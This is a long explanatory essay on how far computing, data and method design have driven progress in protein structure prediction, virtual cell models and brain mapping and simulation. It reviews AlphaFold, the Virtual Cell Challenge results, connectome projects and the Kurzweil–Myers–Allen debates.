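Thompson and colleagues measured the accuracy of protein structure predictions with the GDT_TS score from CASP. The score is the average of the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions when the predicted structure is laid over the real one. A score of 65 usually means that the overall fold is right, while a score above 90 means that the prediction is about as accurate as an experiment. Each additional point takes an estimated 41% more computing. Under Moore's law, computing power grows tenfold in 6.6 years, which by itself would add about one point a year.

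The computing used by the models in the sample grew from 421 million to 12.2 trillion gigaflops (here, billions of operations in total). That is 4.5 tenfold increases, which should add about 30 points. The actual rise was 27 points, from 65 to 92. This close match isn't an independent test, because the slope was fitted to the same models.

Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from CASP but could extract computing figures from only five, and the figure for the first AlphaFold is a guess based on a similar program. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is wide, from about 2 to 11 points.

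A larger sample would help with the uncertainty, but the models also differed in more than computing. Suppose the true relationship is

score = a + b × log₁₀(computing) + c × (quality of the method)

and that the quality of the method rises by d with each tenfold increase in computing, simply because newer models have both. A regression that leaves out the method then gives a slope of b + cd, and nothing in the five points reveals how much of it is b. An R-squared of 0.87 doesn't help, since it would be just as high if the methods had done all the work.

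The paper's appendix has better evidence. The developers of Rosetta, an older program from the University of Washington, ran the same method with increasing amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase added 0.3 points on hard proteins, 0.8 on medium ones and 0.6 on easy ones. These figures come from the appendix's table; its text gives gains of 3% to 8%, which are ten times larger. At the table's rate, 4.5 tenfold steps would have added between one and four points instead of 27.

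Computing may have contributed more than a tenth of the improvement. Rosetta used its extra computing to generate more candidate shapes, whereas AlphaFold 2 used it to train a network, which would have been impractical on the computers of 2000. Thompson and colleagues say that their estimates implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use more computing. That is a reasonable way to count, but a laboratory that bought ten times as many processors and kept its old program would have gained less than the estimates suggest.

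The final training run would have cost about $34,000 at Google's rental price of roughly a dollar per core-hour. It used 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about 11 days, or 34,000 core-hours. Developing the method took many more runs and the salaries of a large team, but a well-funded university group could have afforded the computing for any one run.

### The Protein Data Bank

The data cost far more than the computing. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive of experimental structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries. Most came from X-ray crystallography, the method Kendrew used for myoglobin. Journals and funders later began requiring authors to deposit their structures, and the archive passed 200,000 entries in early 2023. Its US managers put the average cost of determining a structure at about $100,000, so replacing the archive would cost about $20 billion, more than half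 a million times the cost of the training run.

The PDB was unusually suitable for machine learning because every entry records a molecular structure in the same format, and most are accurate to within a fraction of an ångström. CASP provided a fair test of predictions against known structures. Few other parts of biology have similar data or a similar test.

AlphaFold 2 also depended on cheap sequencing. One of its databases contained 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater that nobody had grown in a laboratory. When Jumper and colleagues removed this database and another like it, the average score at CASP fell by 6.1 points, nearly as much as Thompson and colleagues associate with a tenfold cut in computing. Accuracy also dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Faster processors help little with these proteins because the missing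 information is about their evolution.

### Whether chemistry is too complex to compute

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published by early 2014, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that computers would not overcome soon. He observed that chemists had used computers since the 1950s and that a dollar now bought trillions of times more computing, but that problems like folding and the behaviour of drugs in the body were still hard. He explained that the difficulty of these problems grows much faster than their size. An exact calculation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Approximations are faster, but even the fastest and least accurate take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system.

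The consequences depend heavily on which kind of growth applies. The table shows what a trillion times more computing would buy.

| Computing time grows as | Example | Largest solvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| N² | Naam's fastest approximations | 1,000,000 times larger |
| N⁷ | A very accurate approximation that chemists treat as a standard | 52 times larger |
| 2ᴺ | A simple model of exact calculation | 40 units larger |

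Naam's argument is strong for exact calculation but weak for problems that scale as N², where sixty years of progress would have made a huge difference. He was mainly interested in whether an AI could rapidly design better versions of itself, and used chemistry as an analogy.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that results about complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that practical problems rarely require exact answers or a solution to the worst case. One can accept an approximation, specialise in the cases that occur, or replace the problem with an easier one. His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and is NP-hard. By 2007 programs had found a route through 1.9 million places within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Gwern also points to AlphaFold 2 as an answer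 to Naam's folding example.

Gwern was right about protein structure. AlphaFold 2 predicts structures approximately, without solving the Schrödinger equation or following the chain as it folds. It handles proteins that evolution has produced, which are a tiny and unusually tractable fraction of possible chains. Its running time rises from 1.1 minutes for 384 residues to 2.1 hours for 2,500, which is growth at about the 2.5th power of chain length, but most proteins are short enough that this hardly matters.

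But neither essay discusses where a good approximation comes from. For protein structure, it came from half a century of experiments, and the same shortcut isn't available where nobody has collected comparable data. Naam's other example, how a drug behaves inside the body, still lacks such data. His pessimism about it has held up much better, although the shortage of measurements explains this at least as well as the complexity of the chemistry does.

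### What happened after AlphaFold 2

In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predicted structures for nearly every human protein. The release included confident predictions for the positions of 58% of all residues, while experiments had covered 17%. A year later their database had more than 200 million predicted structures, and it now has millions of users.

Crystallographers adopted the predictions quickly. X-ray data lack the positions of the wave peaks, which Perutz recovered with mercury atoms. Crystallographers can also get them from a sufficiently similar known structure, and an AlphaFold prediction is often accurate enough to use instead. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The study is observational, so part of the difference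 may be because more productive laboratories adopted the tool sooner. The total number of structures released by the PDB grew much less, from about 14,000 in 2020 to about 15,000 in 2024.

Experimenters also found that the predictions are less reliable than the best published scores suggest. The crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data from 102 crystals. They reported in 2023 that even the parts predicted with the most confidence had about twice the error of a good experimental structure, and that about 10% of those parts were seriously wrong. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses. The errors matter most to drug designers, because a shift of one or two ångströms can determine whether a molecule fits the protein.

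Many proteins also have more than one shape. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter, of the US National Institutes of Health, tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins that switch between two different folds. In 94% of cases, the predictions matched one of the folds and missed the other. The PDB mostly contains single, static shapes, so a network trained on it tends to predict single, static shapes.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Several groups have since built open models of the same kind. One of them, Boltz-2, which MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how strongly a molecule binds. Its developers report that it approaches the accuracy of detailed physical simulations and runs about a thousand times faster.

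It is less clear how well these models handle molecules unlike the ones they were trained on. In 2025 a Swiss-led group tested several of them on 2,600 newer structures of proteins with small molecules attached, and found that accuracy fell steeply as the examples became less similar to the training data. Another group changed a protein's binding site so that the molecule should no longer have fitted, and the models often put it in the same place anyway. They had apparently learned much more about where such molecules usually bind than about why they bind there. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery sister company, said its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest examples of this kind. It hasn't released the system, so outsiders can't check the claim.

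BioEmu, a model Microsoft researchers published in 2025, combines simulation with machine learning. They trained it on predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation and about 500,000 measurements of protein stability. In an hour on one graphics processor, it generates thousands of plausible shapes of a protein, which could take a conventional simulation months or years. Computing produced part of the training data because simulations can record motions that crystal structures don't show. Any error in the simulations' force field carries over into that data, and the researchers used the stability measurements partly to correct it.

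Patients have gained little directly so far. No approved drug is known to have started from an AlphaFold prediction, and the candidates designed with such tools still have to go through human trials. However, researchers at the University of Washington used Rosetta, an older, physics-based program, to design the protein particle in SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in June 2022. By then most South Koreans had received other vaccines, and the manufacturer suspended production within months for lack of orders.

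## Predicting how cells behave: more computing without the right data

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a change, such as a new drug or the loss of a gene. A good one would let researchers try thousands of treatments on a computer and test only the most promising in the lab. Predicting a cell's response is much harder than predicting a protein's structure, because thousands of kinds of protein affect one another inside a cell, and the same change can have different effects in different cell types. Some researchers simulate the cell's chemistry with equations, while others train a model on measurements of real cells and mostly leave the chemistry out.

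### Simulating a cell from its parts

Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and their colleagues published the first whole-cell model in 2012. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a sexually transmitted bacterium with only 525 genes. The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and uses different mathematics for each. According to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, the processes run separately over short time steps and share 16 variables that describe the cell's state, including the number of copies of each molecule.

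The model's 1,900 parameters come from more than 900 publications, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. Many of these values had been measured in other bacteria, and the team assumed they also applied to *M. genitalium*. The team also assumed the model's 28 processes don't affect each other within a time step, and left out more than 100 genes of unknown function.

*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells matched experimental data on growth rate, chemical composition and gene activity. Some of those data had been used to build the model, which weakens the match as evidence. In a harder test, Karr's team switched off one gene at a time in the model. In 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the real bacterium could survive without that gene.

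Simulating one cell division took about 10 hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium needs, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. The DREAM8 summary puts a run at about one day on a single processor core, which was little computing even by 2012 standards. Adjusting the parameters takes far more. Raising and lowering each of the 1,900 parameters once would take 3,800 runs, or a month on 128 cores. Trying every pair of parameters once would take 1.8 million runs, or 39 years on the same cores. Faster computers would therefore help fit such a model only if there were enough measurements to fit it to.

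Researchers have since built similar models of yeast and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, although the *E. coli* model published in 2020 covers less than half of the bacterium's well-understood genes. *From cultured to uncultured genome sequences* explains that such detailed models aren't feasible for most microbes because nobody knows what many of their genes do or how fast many of their enzymes work. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and our knowledge of these cells has the same gaps.

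### Learning from measurements of single cells

Models trained on data don't need measurements of every enzyme's speed. They mostly use single-cell RNA sequencing, which breaks open a cell and counts the RNA copies of each gene, a rough measure of how active the gene is. Most such data describe cells as researchers found them. Perturbation data instead record how cells change when a gene is altered or a drug is added. In the most common method, Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in thousands of cells, then sequence each cell's RNA. Sequencing kills the cell, so they can't compare the same cell before and after the change. Instead, they compare average RNA counts in altered and untreated cells.

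A model can then learn to predict the effect of switching off a gene it has never seen switched off:

1. Researchers set aside the results for some genes and train the model on the rest. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for instance, used one dataset of 1,092 altered genes and another of 1,543, each with more than 170,000 cells.
2. The model represents each gene as a list of numbers, with similar lists for genes that have similar roles. GEARS bases these on a database of known gene functions. Foundation models, which are large networks first trained on millions of cells, learn them from patterns of gene activity.
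3. The model receives the activity of untreated cells and the name of the altered gene, and predicts the new activity of every gene. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors.
4. For a gene it hasn't seen altered, the model relies on what happened with similar genes.

There are several ways to score the prediction. Let c be the average activity of the genes in untreated cells, y the measured average after the change, and ŷ the prediction. Two common scores are

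L2 error = √( Σ (ŷ − y)² )

Pearson delta = correlation between (ŷ − c) and (y − c)

where the sum covers all the genes being scored. The two can disagree. Suppose the true changes in three genes are +2, −1 and 0, and a model predicts +0.2, −0.1 and 0. Its Pearson delta is a perfect 1, because the directions and proportions are right. Its L2 error is 2.01, barely better than the 2.24 for predicting no change at all.

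### Deep learning against simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models weren't designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step to turn those models' output into predictions.

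The first test was about changing two genes at once. The data came from a leukaemia cell line called K562, in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and measured the L2 error on the 1,000 most active genes. One baseline always predicted no change. The other added up the effects of the two single genes:

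ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − c

The values are logarithms, so if gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, this baseline predicts a sixfold increase. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, about 4%. None of the models detected them better than the "no change" baseline. That baseline can detect some interactions because its prediction is below the sum wherever both genes raise another gene's activity, and the actual combined effect is sometimes below the sum too. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely right.

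The second test was about single genes that the models had not seen altered, using two datasets from K562 and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. Here the simplest baseline predicted the average result of all the alterations in the training data, whichever gene was altered. A slightly more elaborate one was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y contains the measured activity, and b is the average just described. G has ten numbers for each measured gene, and P has ten for each altered gene. W links G and P and contains only 100 numbers. GEARS and the foundation models tested could not consistently beat either baseline.

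Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested what would improve the predictions. Taking G from foundation models trained on millions of unaltered cells gave little benefit over random numbers, but taking P from perturbation data on the other cell line made the linear model consistently better than all the others. A 33-layer version of UCE, which needs more computing, did no better than a four-layer one.

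The researchers used only four datasets from two cell lines and trained each deep-learning model on this task for at most three days. They asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* reports that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

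### Whether the scores or the data are to blame

One reply is that the scores underrate the models. Altering a gene often noticeably changes the activity of only a few dozen others, so most of an L2 error can come from noise in genes that didn't change. Many alterations also cause the same general stress, which makes the average a good guess even though it contains no information about the particular gene. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer studies in which foundation models do better on other scores, and describes the question as open. Ahlmann-Eltze's group had tried Pearson delta and various sets of genes, including those that changed most, and reached the same overall result on pairs. So a poor choice of score probably explains only part of the problem.

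Noise also limits what a model can learn. Cellular Intelligence, a company that develops cell models, announced in November 2026 that its researchers and collaborators had tested more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Performance changed with the logarithm of the noise. Many current methods capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules, so the researchers suggest that better measurements may help more than additional cells.

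### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, started an annual contest modelled on CASP. The institute altered 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received the results for 150 of the genes to train on (Kasianov, 2025, *Arc Institute Opens Virtual Cell Challenge With $175K in AI Benchmarking Prizes*), and the final test used another 100.

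A serious flaw in the scoring let teams raise one of the three scores just by exaggerating their predictions. That score checked whether a prediction was closer to the right experiment than to the others. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that transformed random data could sometimes beat the top models. The organisers acknowledged in Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error, and that models didn't yet consistently beat simple baselines across all scores. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* (pablormier) describes how a team with very little computing power came 14th out of more than 1,200 with a model that trained in minutes.

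The organisers used six scores in 2026 and made the task harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effect of switching genes down in cell lines for which they received only measurements of untreated cells. They could train on any other data. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the top results:

| Team | Score | Main resource |
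|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.440 | Its own atlas of altered cells from more than 200 cell lines |
| FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.335 | 222 public perturbation datasets |
| Xaira Therapeutics | 0.326 | A foundation model trained on 37 million cells |

All three started from measurements of the same gene switched down in other cell lines, then adjusted them to the new one. Such measurements were available for nearly all 300 test genes. Even Xaira corrected its foundation model's predictions this way. The adjustment was the weak part, because the leading models predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. When the same gene was switched down in different lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the predicted ones had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models added little to what a measurement in another cell line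 shows.

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It presents a Google DeepMind model trained on 564 million cells, including data on 15,905 genetic changes, drugs and other treatments. In 32 tests, the model recovered 49% of the signal the researchers considered achievable, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The model learns only how each response differs from the average. According to Google's *CellGemma*, it is one-sixth the size of the company's model from the previous year, so the improvement didn't come from a bigger network.

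The developers ran these tests themselves, and the average response is an easier baseline to beat than the measurements from other cell lines that Burke had in mind. Wang's team also used CellGemma to choose drugs that might make thyroid tumour cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the drugs worked in laboratory-grown cells, though not equally well in every cell line. No patient has yet benefited, and the value of these results for treatment depends on how well they predict effects in patients.

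### Why perturbation data are scarce

The number of possible experiments grows very quickly. For pairs among 20,000 genes, it is

20,000 × 19,999 / 2 = 199,990,000

or about 200 million in one cell type. With 1,000 cells per pair, as in Arc's 2025 experiment, that takes 200 billion cells. At an assumed ten cents per cell it would cost $20 billion, about as much as replacing the entire Protein Data Bank. Testing 100 cell types at three doses and four points in time would multiply the number of experiments by 1,200, to 240 billion.

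Nobody needs to run all of these, because most pairs of genes don't interact much and a good model could fill in many of the gaps. But the model would need examples from the cells that matter, and some are hard to obtain. Arc Institute lists rare cell types, cells that don't multiply outside the body, and diseased cells that don't survive in culture with their original traits intact.

Several groups are now producing data on a large scale. The figures below come from Tahoe Therapeutics, Illumina and ITHome's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*.

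| Project | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M (2025) | About 100 million cells | Drugs on cancer cell lines |
| Tahoe, Arc and Biohub | More than 120 million cells planned | 225,000 combinations of drug and patient |
| Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas | A billion cells, as the name implies | Genes altered in more than 200 cell lines |
| PerturbAI | About 8 million cells | Genes altered across the whole brain |

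A billion cells would be enough to alter each human gene separately in 200 cell lines, with 250 cells for each gene in each line, but none would be left for altering genes in pairs. Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, announced nearly $2 billion in commitments for data and modelling in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026).

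Collecting data on more cells may still be the wrong investment. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that biologists need better instruments, because no current instrument can track thousands of genes in a cell quickly and without killing it. The company Turbine, in *How did we get a regression model to the top*, argues that RNA is only an indirect sign of a cell's state. It wants to judge models by the outcome a researcher cares about, such as whether a drug kills a tumour cell.

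### How to tell whether data are the limit

Tahoe's chief scientist calls data the bottleneck, but his company produces data. A fair test would vary the data, the computing and the model separately. For a given model, one could fit

error = e + a / (computing)^α + b / (data)^β

where e is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If ten times more computing barely reduced the error and ten times more perturbation data reduced it a lot, data would be the limit. The test would have to use new cell types, and researchers would have to repeat some experiments to find out how much of e is noise. If a different model did much better with the same data and computing, its design would matter too.

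The evidence so far suggests that computing is not the main limit. The larger version of UCE did no better, and two people without a foundation model came second in the 2026 Challenge. It is less clear how much performance depends on data and how much on design. Perturbation data improved Ahlmann-Eltze's linear model, but CellGemma's developers credit much of its improvement to design. Illumina had both more data and a new algorithm, so its win doesn't show which mattered more. But it has released the algorithm, which other researchers could train on FlowState's public datasets. If the algorithm still won by a wide margin, the atlas would not be the main reason.

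## Mapping and simulating brains: faster machines and slow understanding

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal electrically and pass their signals on at junctions called synapses. Estimates of the number of synapses start at around 100 trillion. A working computer model of a brain would let researchers test theories of memory or treatments for brain disease without involving patients, and some people have hoped it would also lead to artificial intelligence. Building one requires recordings of neurons' activity, a connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections) and software that combines the two.

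### Kurzweil, Myers and Allen

Kurzweil told a conference in August 2010 that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. He reasoned as follows:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome, which has 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of the genome is repetitive, so compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
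3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers called the premise false. In his view, the genome supplies a set of molecular tools, and the brain takes shape through interactions among billions of cells as the embryo grows. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. RHEB helps control how cells multiply. Nobody can deduce this from the sequence, so biologists learned it by altering proteins and measuring the effects.

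Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one as Myers had reported, and that he had never proposed to derive a brain from a genome. He only wanted to refute the idea that a simulation would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is repetitive, with one module of four neuron types repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that all the software it runs must be simple.

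Kurzweil is right that the genome's size limits how much information a brain can inherit. But storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, four million times his 25 million bytes, so the genome can't list the connections. It can at most supply rules for growing them, and experience then modifies the connections. Even short rules may be very hard to discover. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a nerve impulse fit on a page, but finding them took years of measurement. Kurzweil's argument from repetition is also shaky. *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) reported that neuroscientists still didn't agree on whether the cortex repeats one standard circuit.

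Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to type in an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. He had also named protein folding as an unsolved first step. AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020, but this made little difference to models of the brain.

His best objection was that Kurzweil had no baseline. Kurzweil never said how much of the brain scientists understood, how much remained, or how to measure either. The Human Genome Project had a unit of measurement, and as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out, its difficulty was linear. Reading the last million bases took roughly the same work as reading the first million. Brain research, by contrast, has kept revealing new levels of detail that nobody had planned for.

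Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves called this problem the "complexity brake" in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because a closer look keeps revealing more variation between neurons (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb compared this to astronomy, in which the known universe expanded much faster than rockets improved.

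Allen and Greaves also argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and programmers could get that software by understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three approaches were progressing too slowly to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts found the claims about speed impossible to judge, because Allen and Greaves measured neither the progress so far nor the distance left. Myers had made much the same complaint about Kurzweil.

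In his rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He also denied wanting to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it, according to the excerpt in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*. He wanted researchers to study types of neuron and how groups of them connect, then use what they learned to guide AI.

AI then advanced by a route that both sides had treated as secondary. Large language models are networks of very simple artificial neurons, a mid-twentieth-century idea, trained on enormous amounts of text. They needed a great deal of computing power and hardly any new neuroscience. Allen had noted, as an example, that the AI of his time couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A reader quoted in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* replied that by the time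 a machine could do that, strong AI would probably not be far off. Any current chatbot can make that inference. People still dispute whether such systems have reached human level, but Allen's premise that they would require a deep theory of cognition looks wrong. The success of language models doesn't refute the complexity brake, which is a separate claim about brain science itself.

### How fast the measurements have improved

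*Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces Kurzweil's general answer to doubts about complexity, which is that every aspect of brain research is accelerating. One measurable aspect is the number of neurons recorded at the same time. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of published experiments and found that this number had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from a few hundred neurons to all 86 billion in the human brain would take about two centuries.

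Progress has since sped up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the data rate of recordings, meaning the number of neurons times the number of useful measurements per second, has risen about 100-fold since 2008. It also estimates the cost of mapping one neuron and its connections, in 2025 dollars. The doubling time for the data rate and the halving time for the cost follow from these figures.

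| Quantity | Period | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, by Moore's law | 2008 to 2025 | 360-fold | 2 years |
| Neurons recorded at once | 1950s to 2011 | One or two to a few hundred | About 7 years |
| Data rate of recordings | 2008 to 2025 | About 100-fold | 2.6 years |
| Cost of mapping one neuron | 1986 to 2025 | $16,500 to about $100 | 5.3 years |

The number of neurons researchers can record has recently grown at a rate not far behind Moore's law. Much of this growth comes from calcium imaging, in which researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons in a mouse this way, up from a few thousand in 2008. Electrodes detect activity much faster, and the number of neurons recorded with them has grown from a few hundred to several thousand.

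But the million-neuron recording measured each cell only twice a second, while a neuron's signal lasts about a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues count up to 200 measurements per second as useful. By that standard, complete coverage of a mouse's 70 million neurons would take

70,000,000 × 200 = 14 billion measurements per second

and the million-neuron recording delivers 2 million, or one seven-thousandth. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving individual signals. Light scatters in living tissue, electrodes take up space, and the animal must survive the experiment, so recordings of whole mammalian brains may never get there.

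Connectomics has no such limit, because researchers map dead tissue. They can slice it, photograph it for years if necessary, and buy more microscopes. Researchers will therefore probably be able to map much larger brains than they can record completely.

### Four maps

Researchers make a connectome by cutting brain tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographing every slice with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from one picture to the next.

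| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Share of brain | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | About 300 | About 5,000 chemical synapses | All | All |
| Fruit fly, FlyWire (2024) | About 140,000 | More than 50 million | All | All |
| Mouse, MICrONS (2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% | About 1,700 axons |
| Human (2024) | About 16,000 | About 150 million | Less than 0.0001% | 104 neurons |

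The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge spent about 15 years on its connectome. In the 1970s they tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and went back to coloured pens and printed photographs. They also had to combine pictures from several animals into one composite worm.

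By the time researchers mapped the whole fly brain, computers did most of the tracing. A team that imaged a fly brain in 2018 needed 11.2 hours of human work per neuron. At that speed, 140,000 neurons would have taken nearly 800 working years. The FlyWire project, led from Princeton, used machine learning to trace the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years checking the results and correcting mistakes. This is probably the most valuable thing computers have done for brain mapping, because tracing by hand would have made the map unaffordable.

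The mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Before removing the tissue, the MICrONS researchers showed films to the mouse and recorded about 75,000 of its neurons, so they know both the connections and the activity of many cells. Software traced the neurons and found the synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the results. Images of an entire mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Mapping its 70 million neurons at $100 each would cost $7 billion. That estimate is optimistic because the $100 figure comes from young zebrafish, whose neurons are much smaller and simpler.

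### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating the worm's nervous system. The wiring has been available since 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that an ordinary home computer is powerful enough to simulate it, yet the problem remains unsolved.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't find food or learn. The virtual worm in BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, zigzags towards food. The model simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles and the surrounding water. The developers had electrical measurements from five representative neurons. They assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions, then adjusted the strength of the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings. Many combinations of values produce nearly the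 same activity, so a model fitted this way can reproduce the recordings with the wrong values.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs in all. The signals often differed from what would be expected from the wiring diagram. Part of the reason is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift to cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and the wiring diagram doesn't show them.

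Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from past activity, without modeling the underlying biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict roughly 20 steps ahead, or about 15 seconds, and the predictions improved steadily with more data. Predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms, so these models too are limited by the supply of experiments.

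### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram began the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, long before anyone had mapped a useful amount of mammalian cortex. In 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of 31,000 neurons, about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. When the project closed at the end of 2024, its largest model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

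Blue Brain's researchers measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of sample cells and how densely each type occurs, but they guessed the connections. Their software filled a virtual block of tissue with copies of the sample cells, put possible synapses wherever two cells came close enough, and deleted most of them until their density matched that of real tissue. The simulation then produced spontaneous activity and responses to whisker movements that resembled those of living rats. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that closeness may not determine which cells connect. The MICrONS map has since supported that doubt by showing that some inhibitory neurons connect mainly to particular types of cell, even when others are just as near.

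Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known aim was to simulate the whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that called the plan premature and criticised how the project was run. Markram lost control of it the following year, and the project shifted its emphasis to shared databases, brain atlases and computing services. It ended in 2023, having cost €607 million. It did not produce the simulated human brain that Markram had promised, but it left detailed atlases and a research platform, EBRAINS, that scientists still use.

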